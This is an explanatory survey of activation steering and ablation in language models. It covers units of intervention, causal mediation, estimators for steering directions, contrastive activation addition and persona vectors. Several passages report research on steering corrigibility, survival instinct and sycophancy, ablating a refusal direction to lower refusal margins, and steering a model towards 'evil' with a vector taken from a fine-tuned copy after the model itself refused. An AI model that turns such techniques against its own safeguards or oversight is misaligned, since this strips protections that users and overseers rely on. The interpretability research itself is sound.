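# Choosing the unit of intervention in activation steering and ablation

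## What activation interventions are and what they can target

A language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. The intermediate numbers it computes along the way are called activations. An activation intervention is an experiment in which a researcher changes some of these numbers while the model runs, then compares the output with that of an undisturbed run. Researchers use these experiments to find out what information a model represents and uses, and also to control its behaviour without retraining it. The unit of an intervention is the part of the activations that the researcher changes. It can be as small as one number or as large as the whole output of a layer, and it doesn't have to match any part that the model's designers built.

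### A sentence on its way through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates grammatical agreement with a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet". The next word should be "are" rather than "is" because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and includes information about the token's position. In the original transformer *d* was 512; in large models it can reach the tens of thousands. These vectors pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers, each with an attention part followed by an MLP part (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward layer). Each part adds its output to the vector it receives rather than replacing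 it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at each token position the residual stream.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, eight per layer in the original design. At the token "cabinet", a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of "cabinet" and every earlier token. It converts the scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to average the same tokens' value vectors. If one head puts most of its weight on "keys", it can add the information that the subject is plural to the stream at "cabinet".

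The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a simple function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to *d* numbers. The function's outputs are the activations of the layer's neurons. The original transformer used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and had 2,048 neurons per layer, four times the width of its stream.

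After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream vector at "cabinet" into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. A researcher who studies agreement can therefore measure whether an intervention raises or lowers the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one head's contribution without removing the others, though later layers will respond to the altered sum. The stream's individual coordinates have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Inside the MLP, the neurons' axes do have special status because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately.

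### Steering, ablation and interchange

Let *h* be an activation vector at some point in the model, and let *v* be a unit vector. The dot product *v·h* measures how far *h* extends along *v*.

Steering adds to a unit, or amplifies it, so that the model's behaviour shifts:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case involving Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they turned it up, the model's answers drifted towards the bridge.

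Ablation removes a unit's contribution. For a direction, this means projecting it out:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

For a neuron or a head, the researcher sets the output to zero or replaces it with its average over many inputs.

An interchange intervention replaces the unit's value on one input with its value on another. If *s* is the activation vector at the same place on the second input, then

h′ = h − (v·h)v + (v·s)v

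Here the second input could be "The key to the cabinet". If "is" now becomes the more likely next word, the swapped part carried information about grammatical number. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of these methods, uses "activation patching" as a synonym and notes that other work also applies the term to ablations.

The usual score for all three is the indirect effect, which *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) defines as the value of an output measure on the normal run minus its value after the intervention. In the running example, the measure is the logit difference between "are" and "is".

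### Polysemanticity, superposition and linear representation

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. This is a drawback of using the neuron as the unit of intervention, although neurons are small and researchers can test every one. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to use GPT-4 to write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, under 2 per cent of the total.

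The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "the subject is plural") than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks that had to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When the features were sparse (rarely active), it stored more than two, along overlapping directions. The paper cautions that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

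*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how overlapping storage can work. Three features lie in a plane, along unit vectors 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with value 1, then reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and the reconstruction is exact. But if all three are equally active, the vectors sum to zero, just as they do when no feature is active. The arrangement is therefore useful only when features seldom occur together.

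Overlap between feature directions can also make an intervention affect features it wasn't meant to change. Suppose the second feature is active and a researcher projects out the direction of the first. Because the two directions overlap, the reading of the second feature falls from 1 to ¾.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two features, each on its own neuron. Rotating this arrangement by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions stay at right angles, so a researcher who finds those directions can remove one feature and leave the other intact. In superposition, no choice of coordinates removes all the overlaps between features.

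All of this presupposes that features correspond to directions in the first place. That is the linear representation hypothesis, which in its formal version holds that an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρₙ(x)wₙ

where ρᵢ(x) is the strength of feature *i* on input *x*, and wᵢ is its direction. In the strong form of the hypothesis this is true of all the features that a network uses; in the weak form, of some. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong form, such as days of the week that lie on a circle. The weak form is much harder to refute, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it deserves the name of hypothesis at all. They counted 612 papers that used the phrase by the end of 2025, up from five by the end of 2022, and found that a substantial fraction simply assume it in order to justify a linear method.

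### Four kinds of unit

A **direction** is a line in activation space, given by a unit vector. Apart from the neurons' own axes, a researcher has to estimate directions from data, for instance by subtracting the average activation on singular subjects from the average on plural ones. There are infinitely many candidates, so nobody can try them all. One feature can have two reasonable directions, one along which the model stores it and one along which it is best read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with features for "cat" and "happy" whose stored directions overlap. Separate reading vectors still recover each feature perfectly, because the "cat" reading vector is at right angles to the stored "happy" direction, and the "happy" reading vector is at right angles to the stored "cat" direction.

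A **latent** is one entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active entries at a time. Each latent has an encoder, which determines when and how strongly it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Latents are learned, but the researcher chooses how many there are, so after training there is a finite list to search.

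A **subspace** is the set of all combinations of two or more directions. Researchers usually need labelled examples or a specific hypothesis to find one, and there are again infinitely many candidates. A set of neurons also spans a subspace, and the architecture determines the candidates of this kind. They are finite but too many to enumerate, because *n* neurons form 2ⁿ sets. For the 2,048 neurons of one MLP layer in the original transformer, that number has 617 digits.

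A **component** is a part of the network's own architecture: a neuron, an attention head, an MLP layer or a full layer. Finding components requires no training, and there are few enough to test one by one. However, Mueller and colleagues argue that most components do many things at once. An attention head's output has many dimensions, and heads, too, are almost always polysemantic. A full layer is so broad that finding information somewhere in it explains little about how the model uses that information.

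A layer of three neurons can illustrate how the units differ. Its activations are *h* = (3, 1, 2), and the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2 points equally along the first two neurons. The part of *h* that lies along *v* is (2, 2, 0).

| Unit | Source | Candidates | (3, 1, 2) after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction *v* | estimated from data | infinitely many | (1, −1, 2) |
| Latent with decoder direction *v*, currently writing (1, 1, 0) | SAE training | length of the dictionary | (2, 0, 2) |
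| Subspace of *v* and the third axis | estimated from data | infinitely many | (1, −1, 0) |
| Component: third neuron | architecture | 3 neurons | (3, 1, 0) |
| Component: whole layer | architecture | 1 per layer | (0, 0, 0) |

The first two rows differ even though both concern the same line. Ablating the direction removes everything along *v* on every input, whereas ablating the latent removes only what the latent contributes and changes nothing where the encoder leaves it inactive. The other operations work on the same units. Steering along *v* with α = √2 gives (4, 2, 2). An interchange along *v* with a second input whose activations are (4, 4, 1) takes the part along *v* from that input and keeps the rest of the original, which gives (5, 3, 2).

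### How the unit can change the conclusion

Suppose this layer stores "the subject is plural" along *v*, and three researchers look for it and all measure correctly. On the input above, the signal *v·h* is about 2.83. The first researcher tests single neurons. Zeroing neuron 1 cuts the signal by three quarters and zeroing neuron 2 cuts it by one quarter, so neuron 1 appears to be the main carrier. But another plural sentence might produce (1, 3, 2), which gives the same signal with the shares reversed. The second researcher ablates *v*, sees the signal vanish on both sentences, and reports a single direction. The third ablates the whole layer, also sees the signal vanish, and can report only that the layer matters.

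The findings of real studies depend on the unit in the same way. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons behind number agreement and gender bias in LSTMs, an older type of network. They concluded that a small subset of neurons mediates each and plays no other discernible role. Their search ranged over sets of neurons and penalised large ones. It showed that such small sets were enough, but it could not have found a direction spread thinly across the whole layer.

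A learned unit also depends on the data used to find it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from a finite set of contrasting examples can pick up other factors that happen to occur with the target. If the plural sentences in the sample are longer, the "plural" direction may partly encode length. The operation matters too, because steering can push activations to values that no input would produce. According to *Causal Abstraction*, successful interchange implies some ability to control a model, but controlling a model need not reveal how it reasons.

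Sometimes the difference lies in how researchers describe the information. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers could tell the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's with 99 per cent accuracy, but could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. The lower figures came first and looked like evidence against a linear representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims, so two studies that invoke it may be claiming different things. When two researchers intervene on different units and disagree about the same behaviour, the disagreement may come partly from the units they chose.

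## Deciding which claim the experiment must support

Suppose a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream at the word "cabinet", and the model's next word changes from "is" to "are". The researcher might claim that the vector controls agreement, that the model relies on it to determine agreement, or that the model represents plurality there. The experiment supports the first claim and leaves the other two open.

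In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. Their count depends on how they interpreted ordinary verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so it is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which apply to refusal as follows. An associational question is whether activations predict that the model will refuse a request. An interventional question is whether changing the activations changes how often it refuses. A counterfactual question is whether, on a particular prompt where the model complied, a different activation would have made it refuse. Evidence from one level doesn't settle a question at a higher one. For example, a classifier may predict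 refusal from a layer's activations only because something in an earlier layer influences both the activations and the refusal.

### Five claims and their tests

| Claim | Test | Result that refutes it | Least demanding unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control:** changing the unit shifts the behaviour | Steering at several strengths on new prompts | The behaviour doesn't shift, or a matched control shifts it as much | One direction |
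| **Sufficiency:** the unit's value can bring the behaviour about | Interchange from an input with the behaviour into one without it | The behaviour doesn't appear | One component at one token position |
| **Necessity:** the behaviour depends on the unit | Ablation, or interchange from an input without the behaviour | The behaviour persists | One component |
| **Removal:** the information is gone | Ablation, then new classifiers trained on the altered activations | A new classifier recovers the information | A subspace, enlarged until new classifiers fail |
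| **Representation:** the model represents the concept in this unit | Interchange on varied inputs, with a prediction for each | The outputs don't match the predictions | The unit named in the claim |

Control is the easiest claim to support because it doesn't require showing that the model uses the direction on its own. The researcher still needs a matched control, meaning a random or irrelevant unit of the same kind, size and strength, because a hard enough push in almost any direction will disturb the output. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) observed in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* that most methods aim at either understanding or control, seldom both.

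To test sufficiency, the researcher sets the unit to a value it takes on a real input. A full layer passes trivially if the researcher swaps its output at every token position, because everything the model computes afterwards depends on that output. The test becomes informative when the researcher swaps the output of only one component at one position.

Sufficiency doesn't imply necessity, because a model can have several routes to the same output. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as hard to establish because it is a counterfactual claim. This is somewhat easier in a neural network, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the unit ablated. Deciding what else to hold fixed is harder. Mueller and colleagues note that when researchers ablate one attention head, other heads can compensate. If the behaviour persists for this reason, the head wasn't necessary, but it may still have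 produced the behaviour in the normal run.

An ablation can also stop a behaviour while leaving the information in place. One way to test for removal is to train a classifier to find the information, project out the direction it uses, and repeat until no linear classifier succeeds. A later method, LEACE, provably prevents any linear classifier from recovering the information. A nonlinear classifier might still recover it, so researchers who claim removal should state which classifiers they tried.

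For a claim about representation, Joshi and colleagues ask for evidence that the effect carries over to other kinds of input, that it is specific to the concept, and that the intervention combines predictably with the model's other computations. The choice of unit matters more for this claim than for the others, because a direction that predicts a concept well may be only one part of a larger subspace. In that case, classifiers trained on different datasets will find different directions.

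Even a careful analysis can find structure where there is none. In a 2009 study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), named after that study, reports that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can likewise produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random, untrained weights. Repeating an analysis on such a network is therefore a useful check on a claim that a trained network represents something.

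The layers where interventions affect a model's recall of a fact aren't necessarily the best layers to edit to change that fact. The essay *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* recounts how researchers traced factual knowledge to particular MLP layers by measuring where interventions affected recall. Later work found that this tracing didn't predict which layers were best to edit, and that optimised edits at random locations could work just as well.

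### Causal mediation analysis

The table gives only pass-or-fail results. Causal mediation analysis, by contrast, measures how much of an effect passes through a particular unit. It treats the input as a cause, the output as its effect, and the unit as a mediator between them.

Let *x* be "The keys to the cabinet" and *x′* be "The key to the cabinet". Let *m* again be the logit difference between "are" and "is", and let *z* be the output of one attention head, which takes the value *z₁* on *x* and *z₂* on *x′*. The expression do(*z* = *z₂*) means that the researcher sets the head's output to *z₂*, whatever the model would have computed. Then:

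Total effect = m(x) − m(x′)

Indirect effect = m(x) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Direct effect = m(x) − m(x′ | do(z = z₁))

The total effect depends only on the two inputs, so it isn't evidence about any particular unit. The indirect effect is the change in output when only the head takes its value from the other sentence. The direct effect is the change in output when the sentence changes but the head keeps its original value.

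Four runs of the model, with invented numbers, are enough to calculate all three:

| Sentence | Source of the head's output | *m* | More likely word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | the same sentence | 4 | are |
| The key to the cabinet | the same sentence | −2 | is |
| The keys to the cabinet | "The key to the cabinet" | 1 | are |
| The key to the cabinet | "The keys to the cabinet" | 1 | are |

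The total effect is 4 − (−2) = 6. The indirect effect is 4 − 1 = 3, so half of the total passes through this head. The direct effect is also 4 − 1 = 3. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here, but they may not when the head's influence depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

In this example the head is sufficient for "are" but not necessary. Its plural value makes "are" more likely even in the singular sentence, but the model still produces "are" in the plural sentence without that value. A researcher who ran only one of the two interchanges would test either sufficiency or necessity, but not both.

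The indirect effect also depends on the replacement value. Suppose the researcher ablates the head by setting it to the average of *z₁* and *z₂*. If *m* changes linearly between those values, it falls to 2.5 and the indirect effect is 1.5, half of what it was before, although the head is the same. A report of an indirect effect therefore has to state both the unit and the replacement value.

### Matching the unit to the purpose

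Mueller and colleagues argue in a survey (*Computational Linguistics*, March 2026) that interpretability researchers often leave their causal units undefined and evaluate them with ad hoc tests. The survey classifies studies by the type of mediator they use and how they search for it. The main trade-off is that finer-grained units leave more candidates to search.

Mueller and colleagues think that components may be enough if the goal is to locate a behaviour. The search needs no theory of how the model works, but an exact search requires running the model for every candidate, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once, though less accurately, and the researcher can then check the highest-scoring candidates with real interventions. Full layers take the least compute to search, but intervening on them often has side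 effects.

A researcher who has a hypothesis about how the model performs a task can look for a subspace that fits it. One method learns a rotation of the activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between inputs, and adjusts the rotation until the outputs match the hypothesis. This can find a variable spread over many neurons. But the researcher has to anticipate the mechanism, and the search can overfit when there is little data.

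For researchers without a hypothesis, the survey suggests starting with fine-grained units found without labels, such as SAE latents. These may correspond to concepts that nobody thought to look for. However, SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, a person or a language model has to label the latents, and researchers may have to retrain the SAE after substantial fine-tuning of the model.

More recent evidence weakens the survey's case against neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, so a polysemantic neuron can still have a fairly clear effect each time it activates. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone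 and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. The survey, however, cites an experiment in which ablating SAE latents was significantly more effective than ablating neurons. These results are compatible because one concerns steering and the other ablation.

### Unit, estimator, operation, site and strength

An intervention involves at least five choices, one of which is the unit. The other four are the estimator (the procedure and data used to find the unit), the operation (what the researcher does to the unit, and under what condition, if any), the site (the layer and token positions), and the strength (the size of the change).

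Papers often name only one or two of these. A comparison described as "SAE against steering vector" could look like this:

| Choice | "SAE" | "Steering vector" |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | one latent | one direction |
| Estimator | SAE trained on general text; latent chosen by its label | difference in means on labelled examples |
| Operation | amplify the latent wherever it is active | add the vector at every chosen position |
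| Site | layer 12, whole text | layer 16, answer only |
| Strength | twice the normal activation | tuned for the best score |

If the steering vector wins, the reason could be the labelled data, the later layer or the tuning. The SAE could have fewer side effects because the latent is inactive on most text. The same question about what differed applies to broad results, such as the finding in *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs.

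A researcher can separate these explanations by changing one choice at a time. To compare estimators, the researcher adds the latent's decoder direction at the same layer and positions as the difference-in-means vector, scaled to the same length. To test whether the condition matters, the researcher compares adding the decoder direction everywhere with adding it only where the latent is active. Neurons raise the same issue. Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds a fixed vector multiplied by an activation that depends on the input.

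The estimator can matter even when the unit is always a single direction. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) cites *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators* (Hewitt, 2026) among the evidence that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than difference-in-means vectors, while preserving text quality and avoiding unwanted effects on other behaviours. A poor result with a difference-in-means vector is therefore weak evidence against directions in general.

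In a recent case, the result depended on both the data used to estimate the direction and the rule for setting the strength. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics by editing its weights to stop it from getting stuck in loops. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, showed that the edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activations. Astra had estimated the direction from short synthetic texts with and without repetition, which worked substantially better than using Qwen's own outputs. Wang and colleagues improved the result further by training a second vector to set the strength, without changing the direction.

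Strength can determine which behaviour appears. Hewitt trained one steering vector that steers for four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, when added at four different strengths. Hewitt optimised the vector to do this, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary vectors do the same. However, Hewitt sees no reason to regard difference-in-means vectors or SAE directions as more natural than this one. At a minimum, describing a vector as "the direction for negative sentiment" requires stating the strengths at which it has that effect.

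### The researcher's choice of variables

Researchers must decide what to measure before they can use any of these methods. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that causal inference can neither make that decision nor validate it. In an example the essay takes from epidemiology, the question of whether obesity causes death has no definite meaning until someone specifies how a person's weight would change, and over what period. Similarly, "helpfulness" and "helpfulness that doesn't increase the provider's liability" are different variables, and an experiment on one may provide little evidence about the other.

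More flexible methods don't avoid the problem. The essay cites a result that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they place no restriction on how they map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They usually prevent this by allowing only linear maps, but that restriction is also a choice. Joshi and colleagues also point out that a method can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the examples it learns from.

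In the agreement experiment, "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" differ both in whether the subject is plural and in whether the first noun is plural. A head that tracked only whether the first noun is plural would therefore pass every test on this pair. "Behind the keys, the cabinet" separates the two variables because its first noun is plural and its subject is singular.

The essay recommends reporting the choice so that other people can dispute it. Researchers would define each variable in plain language, use a language model to apply the definition to text, have people check the labels, and publish the labelling procedure with the code. The definition may still be wrong, but a critic could then go through a hundred of the labelled examples, propose a better definition and run the intervention again.

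## Using a single direction

Most steering methods add one vector to the residual stream. A researcher obtains this vector by collecting contrasting inputs, choosing a layer and token position, estimating a direction, normalising it, and choosing a strength using data held out from the estimate.

### Contrasting inputs, layer and token position

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses pairs of prompts that differ by only one letter, to keep unrelated differences between the inputs out of the direction. Each prompt is a multiple-choice question followed by an answer, "A" or "B", and only one of the two answers shows the behaviour under study. If that answer were always "A", the direction would partly encode the letter.

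Loosely matching harmful and harmless requests can inflate a result. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, estimated a direction from spoken requests of both kinds and measured how far ablating it lowered the refusal margin, which compares the logits of words that open a refusal with those of words that open a compliant answer. The margin fell by 7.10 when the harmless requests came from fixed templates but by only 1.79 when they were naturally worded, so much of the larger drop may have come from the wording.

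The activations should come from a place where the model has already computed the property. Panickssery and colleagues recorded them at the answer letter. For a trait that shows throughout a response, researchers can average over all the response's tokens. In Llama 2 7B Chat, activations began to group by behaviour about a third of the way through the layers. The change was sometimes abrupt, as with the refusal examples, which separated at layer 10 but not at layer 9. Panickssery and colleagues then steered at each layer and found the largest effects around layer 13.

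### Four ways to estimate the direction

Let *h⁺* be an activation vector from an input with the property and *h⁻* one from an input without it. The difference-in-means vector is

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

For paired examples, Im and Li (2025) proved in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that the mean difference is the vector *v* that minimises the average of ‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖². By this measure, it is the single shift that brings the negative examples closest to their positive partners. This is because the average squared error is the sum of the variance of the differences, which *v* can't affect, and the squared distance between *v* and the mean difference, which is zero when the two are equal. The proof is about distances between activations, so it doesn't guarantee the largest change in the model's output.

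A linear probe is a classifier with a weight vector *w*. With *y* = 1 for positive examples, *y* = 0 for negative ones, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability, training minimises

−mean[ y log σ(w·h) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w·h)) ]

A linear classifier is trained to separate examples with a property from those without it, which can favour a different direction from the difference in means. Suppose the property raises two coordinates by 1 each, but the second also varies with the topic and has nine times the variance of the first. If the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the best linear classifier weights them 9 to 1. Adding its weight vector would mostly move the first coordinate, although the property moves both equally. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the difference-in-means direction may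 not best separate the two classes.

The top principal component is the unit vector *w* along which the activations vary most. It maximises

mean[ (w·(h − mean(h)))² ]

If the topic changes the activations more than the property does, the first principal component will follow the topic. When Im and Li plotted activations for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the positive and negative examples differed in a direction almost perpendicular to this component. Some methods instead take the first principal component of the differences between paired examples, but this can also fail. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, the differences would have no variance and the component would be undefined. The component's sign is also arbitrary, since *w* and −*w* capture the same variance. The *EasySteer* (2025) library flips the vector if the negative examples have the higher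 average projection onto it.

Finally, a researcher can train the vector by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed. For example responses that show the property, training maximises

Σₜ log P(yₜ | prompt, earlier tokens; with h + v in place of h)

where *yₜ* is the response's token at position *t*. This is the only one of the four that optimises the model's output. It takes more computation, because each training step has to pass gradients back through the model.

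Wu and colleagues compared all four on 500 concepts, with 144 training examples per concept, at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, they tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half of the test instructions and reported its score on the other half. The detection score in the table is the probability that an example with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines ratings for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

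| Estimator | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Top principal component of positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Gradient-trained vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| ReFT-r1: gradient-trained for both steering and detection | 0.938 | 0.543 |

The probe detected concepts as well as difference in means did but steered less than half as well, so classification accuracy is not a reliable way to choose a steering vector. Im and Li likewise found that difference in means beat a classifier and two kinds of principal component on each of seven behaviours in a Llama chat model. On corrigibility, for example, it reached 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 82 for the classifier and 68 and 62 for the components.

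The two gradient-trained vectors ranked first and last, so the details of training matter a lot. During training, ReFT-r1's strength depended on how strongly the input already expressed the concept, while the plain version always added the same vector. At test time, Wu and colleagues added both in the same way as the difference-in-means vector. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* and found that learned interventions tended to balance effect and side effects better than those without optimisation. Difference in means is still a sensible first attempt because it takes little compute and has no training settings to get wrong.

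### Addition and projection

Dividing the estimated vector by its length gives a unit vector, r = v/‖v‖. Without this step, the length of *v* would affect the strength of the intervention, and that length depends on the estimator. With *x* as the activation vector to change, steering and ablation along *r* are

addition: x + αr

projection: x − (x·r)r

For *x* = (3, 1, 2) and the unit vector *r* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the component of *x* along *r* is *x*·*r* = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Projection subtracts 2.6*r* = (1.56, 2.08, 0) and leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2). Addition with α = 4 adds 4*r* = (2.4, 3.2, 0) and gives (5.4, 4.2, 2).

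A second input, with activations (4, −3, 2), has a reading of zero along *r*. Projection leaves it unchanged, while addition still moves it by (2.4, 3.2, 0). Addition makes the same change to every input, whether or not the property is present. Projection changes each input in proportion to its reading, and raises negative readings to zero. This is why projection suits claims of necessity and addition claims of control. However, zero isn't always a neutral value. If ordinary text has an average reading of 5, a reading of zero is unusual, and replacing the reading with the average may disturb the model less.

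### Angle and norm

Adding a vector changes both the angle between *x* and *r* and the norm of *x*, which is its length. The new norm follows from

‖x + αr‖² = ‖x‖² + 2α(x·r) + α²

| Operation | Result | Norm | Angle to *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 2) | 3.74 | 46° |
| Addition, α = 4 | (5.4, 4.2, 2) | 7.13 | 22° |
| Projection | (1.44, −1.08, 2) | 2.69 | 90° |

As α decreases from zero, the norm falls until α = −2.6, which is the same as projection, then rises and exceeds its original value beyond α = −5.2. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the same expansion to explain why deleting a signal shortens the stream vector while injecting a large opposite signal can lengthen it.

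The same α also turns short vectors more than long ones. If *x* were ten times longer, adding 4*r* would reduce the angle only from 46° to 42°. Strengths from different papers are therefore hard to compare, especially because some papers scale a unit vector and others scale the raw mean difference. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) set the strength as a fraction of the average norm at the chosen layer in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, which makes it comparable across models.

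To separate the two effects, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied seven models on four datasets for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They found that the information about these concepts was in the direction of each activation vector. Probes given only the direction did about as well as probes given the whole vector, while probes given only the norm did little better than chance.

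The norm still affected the quality of the output. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated each vector until its cosine with *r* reached 0.7, then varied only the norm. Lengthening the vectors to 1.2 times their original norm improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores for the target concept varied by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across the norms they tried. All these tests used difference-in-means directions at a single layer, three quarters of the way through each model.

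Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that turning a vector while keeping its norm leaves less room for other information. In the example, shrinking (5.4, 4.2, 2) back to its original norm gives (2.83, 2.20, 1.05), so the third coordinate falls by nearly half although *r* has no component there. But this can't be the whole explanation. In the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models they tested, every later layer rescales the stream to a standard size before using it, so the next layer gets the same input from the long and short versions. However, the later layers' own additions change the longer vector less, because they are smaller relative to it.

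### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA) in 2023. CAA averages the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs of prompts and adds the result, times a multiplier, at every position after the user's prompt. An earlier method used the difference from a single pair, which didn't work consistently across behaviours.

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on 50 held-out questions each and recorded the average probability of the answer that showed the behaviour. These are some of the results for Llama 2 13B Chat:

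| Behaviour | Multiplier −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

For six of the seven behaviours, adding the vector raised the average score and subtracting it lowered the score. The exception was sycophancy, where adding the vector lowered the score slightly. Because these are averages, some individual inputs may have moved the wrong way. The researchers also compared layers on the held-out questions, so the effects at the best layer may be somewhat overstated. Larger multipliers made the model's open-ended answers worse.

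### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to whole responses. Their persona vectors start from a written description of a trait. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and showed that the vectors could predict and control the personality changes caused by fine-tuning on narrow data.

In the protocol Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe, the model answers 20 questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to show its opposite, with five phrasings of the instruction. A second model scores every response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard those below a threshold. They average the activations over each remaining response and take the difference in means between the two conditions.

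In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extended this to 53 traits in two models, with steering strengths from 0 to 2.5. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. They called it steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. Most of the remaining traits were intractable.

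| Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 24 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 29 | 5 |

The missing trait for gpt-oss-20b is "evil", because the model refused to write the positive examples. A vector from a fine-tuned version did steer the original model towards evil, so the problem was in collecting the examples. In Qwen3-8B, the average gain was 21.4 points for general traits such as sarcasm, but only 3.8 for traits that help an AI agent complete tasks, such as resourcefulness. All nine of these agent traits were natural in both models. A trait that starts at 95 can't gain more than 5 points, so a small gain doesn't show that the direction is ineffective. Subtracting the vector would be a better test for such traits. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that subtraction does suppress traits, though for some traits adding and subtracting have unequal effects.

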